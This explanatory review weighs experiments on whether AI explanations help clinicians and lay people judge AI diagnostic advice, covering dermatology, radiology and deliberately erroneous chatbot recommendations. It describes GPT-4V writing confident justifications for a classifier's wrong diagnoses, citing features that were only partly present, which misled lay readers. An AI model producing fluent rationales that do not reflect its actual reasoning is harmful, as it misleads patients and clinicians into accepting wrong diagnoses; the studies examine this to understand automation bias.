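The AI in the 2025 melanoma study was somewhat more accurate than the one in the 2024 study, with a test score of 86.5% compared with 81%. Chanda and colleagues give this as one possible reason the results differed. The researchers collected the data for the 2025 study between December 2023 and June 2024, and today's AI systems may be more accurate still. With a more accurate AI, clinicians would benefit more on average from accepting its advice more often, but that benefit would not be evidence that they had become better at finding its remaining errors.

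#### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that people check an explanation when the benefit seems worth the effort. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Over-reliance was affected by how difficult the task and the explanation were and by how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

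These were not clinical tasks, and a doctor has better reasons than a small payment to avoid mistakes, but she also has other patients waiting. The theory would explain why the clinicians in Naiseh and colleagues' studies skipped long explanations. It also suggests that an explanation that worked in a laboratory might fail on a busy ward, where clinicians have less time for the same check.

Timing may matter for the same reason. Clinicians who have not yet formed an opinion can use an explanation in place of their own analysis. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that reliance increased when explanations came first. But Cabitza and colleagues found higher performance when clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before assessing the case themselves. Both findings could be true if the AI is usually right, because greater reliance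 would then tend to raise performance.

#### The outcome measured

In a survey of 97 clinicians, participants rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for understandability and trust. The neurosurgeons who used a heat map to read brain scans were not significantly more accurate with it. People can understand and like a picture that does not change their diagnosis. In another experiment, counterfactuals did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not experts.

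Only five of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Without all three, it is hard to tell why an explanation worked or failed. If accuracy does not improve, clinicians may have distrusted the AI and ignored it, or they may have trusted it more and accepted more of both its right and wrong advice, with the benefits and harms cancelling out. A hospital would need to respond quite differently in each case.

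Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' decisions changed over time. None examined the effect of giving clinicians feedback on how well they used the AI. A heat map that misleads a radiologist in her first week might become useful once she has seen how the map looks when the AI is wrong, but she would have to find out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

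## Experiments on explanations written by language models

A heat map leaves the reader to work out why the coloured area matters, whereas a language model can describe a feature of the image, explain what it suggests, and connect it to the diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, suggest that people find this kind of explanation easier to take in than a heat map or a set of similar images. They also think it can change what people see. Someone who has just read that a mole has an irregular border may look at an ambiguous edge and decide it is irregular.

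A language model can argue for a wrong diagnosis about as easily as for a right one, and its argument may not reflect the process that produced the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no studies that had tested this directly. Xu and colleagues did test it in experiments, but their results are much clearer for lay people than for physicians.

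### Four formats and two orders

Xu and colleagues recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students in 2024. The lay people each judged 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of ordinary moles, with advice from a classifier that was right on ten and wrong on two. The physicians and students had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin diseases, and the classifier was right about 79% of the time.

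Everyone saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see one of the following with it:

- nothing more
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to work human-first or AI-first. Everyone answered twice, and the AI-first groups gave their second answer with the advice hidden.

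The classifier made all the diagnoses. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's answer and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. They told it to write short bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of, and add nothing else, even when the classifier was wrong. GPT-4V therefore had no opportunity to give evidence against the classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident.

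In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person who saw some asymmetry in the mole would have found the explanation convincing. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Checking that a feature was present would not have exposed these errors unless the reader also knew that harmless moles can have it.

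### Lay people followed both right and wrong advice more

When lay people judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or ordinary moles, AI advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The advice therefore reduced false alarms but did not clearly help people find cancer.

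The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on what people saw with the diagnosis:

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which draws on the published version, gives the same figures for written explanations.

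All three kinds of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, and written explanations increased both the most. They came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, advice with a written explanation would lead them to higher accuracy than plain advice only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, plain advice would lower people's accuracy by 3 points, and advice with an explanation would lower it by nearly 4.

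These differences are uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested each separately and found that written explanations did not significantly increase the gain from right advice (p = 0.18) or the loss from wrong advice (p = 0.11), compared with plain advice. The explanations did significantly widen the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice (p = 0.03). This supports the conclusion that written explanations make lay people more dependent on whether the AI is right, but the extra harm from wrong advice could be considerably smaller or larger than 6.5 points.

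Lay people were also poor at judging the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right, low-rated written explanations still raised lay people's accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than low-rated heat maps or similar images. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that vague or generic explanations were more convincing to non-experts. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

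This matters to clinicians because many patients now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, points out that a doctor may then have to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of a wrong one. A convincing explanation from the chatbot could make the patient harder to talk out of it, even if the doctor never looks at the AI's advice.

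### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Physicians' results looked quite different. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and advice raised this by about 21 percentage points, to 33%. The gain was largest with plain advice and smallest with written explanations:

| Shown with the diagnosis | Gain in first-choice accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 25.8 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points |
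| Similar images | 21.0 points |
| Written explanation | 17.7 points |

The 8-point difference between plain advice and written explanations was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 21-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4-point advantage. This result does not justify withholding explanations from doctors.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to wrong advice, and Zewe goes further, writing that clinicians caught the AI's errors. But physicians were nearly always wrong before they saw any advice, so they probably had few right answers to lose. If the cases the AI got wrong were as difficult for them as the rest, they would have started with 11 or 12 right answers in every 100 such cases. Even if they had followed every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy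 would have fallen by less than 12 points, which is less than it fell for lay people given plain advice.

The small number of physicians makes this worse. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, so each group had about 20 people, who each saw two or three wrong answers from the AI. The result for each format therefore depends on what happened to about half a dozen right answers, which is far too few to show that physicians can resist a persuasive explanation.

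Accuracy also does not capture some over-reliance. Suppose a physician first writes "psoriasis" for a rash caused by Lyme disease, then changes to "eczema" because the AI suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy score stays at zero. The change could still affect the patient, who would get a different treatment. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had written before.

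Physicians were also cautious about correct advice. They could have reached about 79% accuracy by always putting the AI's diagnosis first, but they reached 33%. The AI's answer was often lower on their lists, since the share of cases with the correct diagnosis anywhere in their top three rose from 16% to about 60%. Physicians who are reluctant to put any AI diagnosis first will resist some wrong ones even if they can't tell wrong advice from right.

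The task may partly explain the low starting accuracy. Xu and colleagues chose four main diseases that physicians diagnose less accurately on dark skin, and gave participants a photograph without a medical history or a chance to examine the patient. A family doctor who can't identify a rash from a photograph would normally ask questions or refer the patient. The physicians also took part online, and the data include an age group under 18, so some probably filled in the form carelessly.

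### Students, physicians and deference

Medical students are a fairer comparison with physicians than lay people are, because students and physicians did the same task. Students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also classed participants as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

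This definition does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. Take a physician who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing a case correctly. If the AI is wrong in two or three of her cases, she has about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and would then count as deferential. A lay person who also ignores the AI but is right 70% of the time would have only a 9% chance of getting both cases wrong if the AI were wrong in two of his.

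Xu and colleagues also found that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any advice (among lay people, 65.8% compared with 72.5%). They take this as a sign that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but the definition of deference would produce some of this association by itself. The same problem affects the comparison between students and physicians, although the analysis adjusted for participants' knowledge of skin disease.

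It is reasonable to expect experience to help. Xu explains in Zewe's article that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. This remains an interpretation because the experiments recorded people's answers, not how they read the explanations.

Other evidence points the same way but is limited. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation in breast imaging, tested radiology residents at two levels of training. Residents at the higher level had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). But the study included only about 20 residents, who read written descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves. An effect that large from so few people is likely to shrink in a bigger study.

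### Confidence and the order of advice

The most favourable result for written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Without AI, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. Digital Health Insights interprets this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious.

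That claim may be too strong. A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 corresponds to about 26 data points, which suggests one per physician rather than one per case. If so, the result means that more accurate physicians tended to be more confident. It does not show that a physician was more confident about the cases she got right, which she would need to know to decide when to ask a colleague.

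Seeing the AI's advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share that Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first groups, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points (four or five people), in the group with written explanations.

Order made no clear difference to final accuracy. In the second round, when everyone had seen the same information, accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues recommend human-first work to protect independent judgement. These results give that recommendation some support, but they don't show that it would lead to more correct diagnoses.

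### Deliberate errors in a language model's advice

Incorrect AI advice can reduce physicians' accuracy more on cases they are able to diagnose themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

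Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% for physicians who received error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on each of those cases by about 28 points.

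Qazi and colleagues conclude that errors in the AI's recommendations induced automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI, and the physicians who received flawed recommendations also lacked good advice on three of the six cases. Suppose physicians would score 60% alone and 90% with correct advice. A physician who noticed and ignored every error would still score 30 percentage points lower on those three cases than one with error-free advice. Her average over all six cases would be 15 points lower, about the difference observed in the trial, even though she never over-relied on the AI.

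That example probably exaggerates the value of correct advice. In the trial of structured exchanges described earlier, AI advice added 7 to 10 points compared with conventional resources. If correct advice helped about as much in this trial, its absence from half of the cases would explain around 5 points of the drop, and over-reliance could account for most of the rest. This trial is therefore reasonable evidence that wrong advice harmed the physicians' decisions, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

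Training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistan trial from errors, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it helped. Medical schools are starting to offer such training earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a chatbot. The Pakistan trial is a reason to test whether such teaching reduces errors before relying on it.

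### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The trial in Pakistan did not compare advice with and without explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did so with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, and the others had one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

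| Output | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the other two. This is the opposite of Xu and colleagues' ranking, in which physicians gained least from written explanations. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

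Their other results don't fit that conclusion well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasons apparently did not make wrong advice more persuasive, but they did not help radiologists reject it either. These rates come from only four or five wrong diagnoses for each format, and radiologists may sometimes have made the same mistake independently of the AI.

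Part of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses by GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning can improve a language model's answers, and GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step than when it used the plain format. A radiologist who always followed the AI would have gained 5 percentage points from that case, compared with the 7-point difference between the two groups.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of the AI's accuracy. After adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, they found that radiologists shown step-by-step reasons had about 1.7 times the odds of being right as those shown the plain format. When they used only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. They note that this restriction excludes the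 cases in which the AI's advice could make the most difference. The evidence that the explanation itself helped is therefore mixed.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it resembles the way doctors are taught to reason and should have encouraged radiologists to consider alternatives. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63–80% of the time. For three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Showing people alternatives evidently does not guarantee that they will weigh them, at least when the AI ranks them. Proposals to show evidence on several diagnoses may have the same problem, though a list with no ranking, or one with evidence against each diagnosis, might work better.

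### A warning from other models

A clinician may be helped more by a separate sign that an answer is doubtful than by further argument for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups could consult recommendations for six written cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

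Qazi and colleagues compared two groups of physicians. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

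Because both groups received the same errors, this is a cleaner comparison than the 2025 trial. The rating also gives the physician evidence that depends on whether the answer is right, which an explanation written to defend the answer does not. But the physicians saw the overall accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The main result also combines cases with and without errors, so some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting more of the right advice.

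Deliberate errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers changed recommendations that might otherwise have been right, so three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with the changed versions. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one. The light would then be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check less carefully than if there were no light.

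### Results from older models

Xu and colleagues used text written by GPT-4V, Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and the 2025 trial used ChatGPT-4o. Much more capable models have replaced all three. The error rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a current system would be wrong, particularly since researchers inserted some of the errors or selected cases to include a fixed number of them.

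The effect of written explanations on average accuracy would probably be better with a current model. If an AI were right in 95 of 100 cases and lay people reacted as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiment, written explanations would raise their accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points, compared with just over 7 for plain advice. In the five cases where the AI was wrong, they would be misled at the same rate as in the experiment.

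It is harder to predict how persuasive a newer model's text would be when the answer is wrong. A model that writes better might make a stronger case for a wrong diagnosis if given the same instructions. But a model that interprets images better might detect that the mole does not look like a melanoma and include that in its text, if its instructions allowed it. Much depends on how developers set up the model. GPT-4V had to defend another program's answer and leave out everything else. A model that makes its own diagnosis could also report its uncertainty.

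Physicians who use language models every day may learn to discount fluent prose, or they may get used to accepting it. Repeating Xu and colleagues' comparison using a current model would help to settle this, provided the physicians could diagnose most of the cases correctly unaided, so that the study could show whether they abandoned correct answers.
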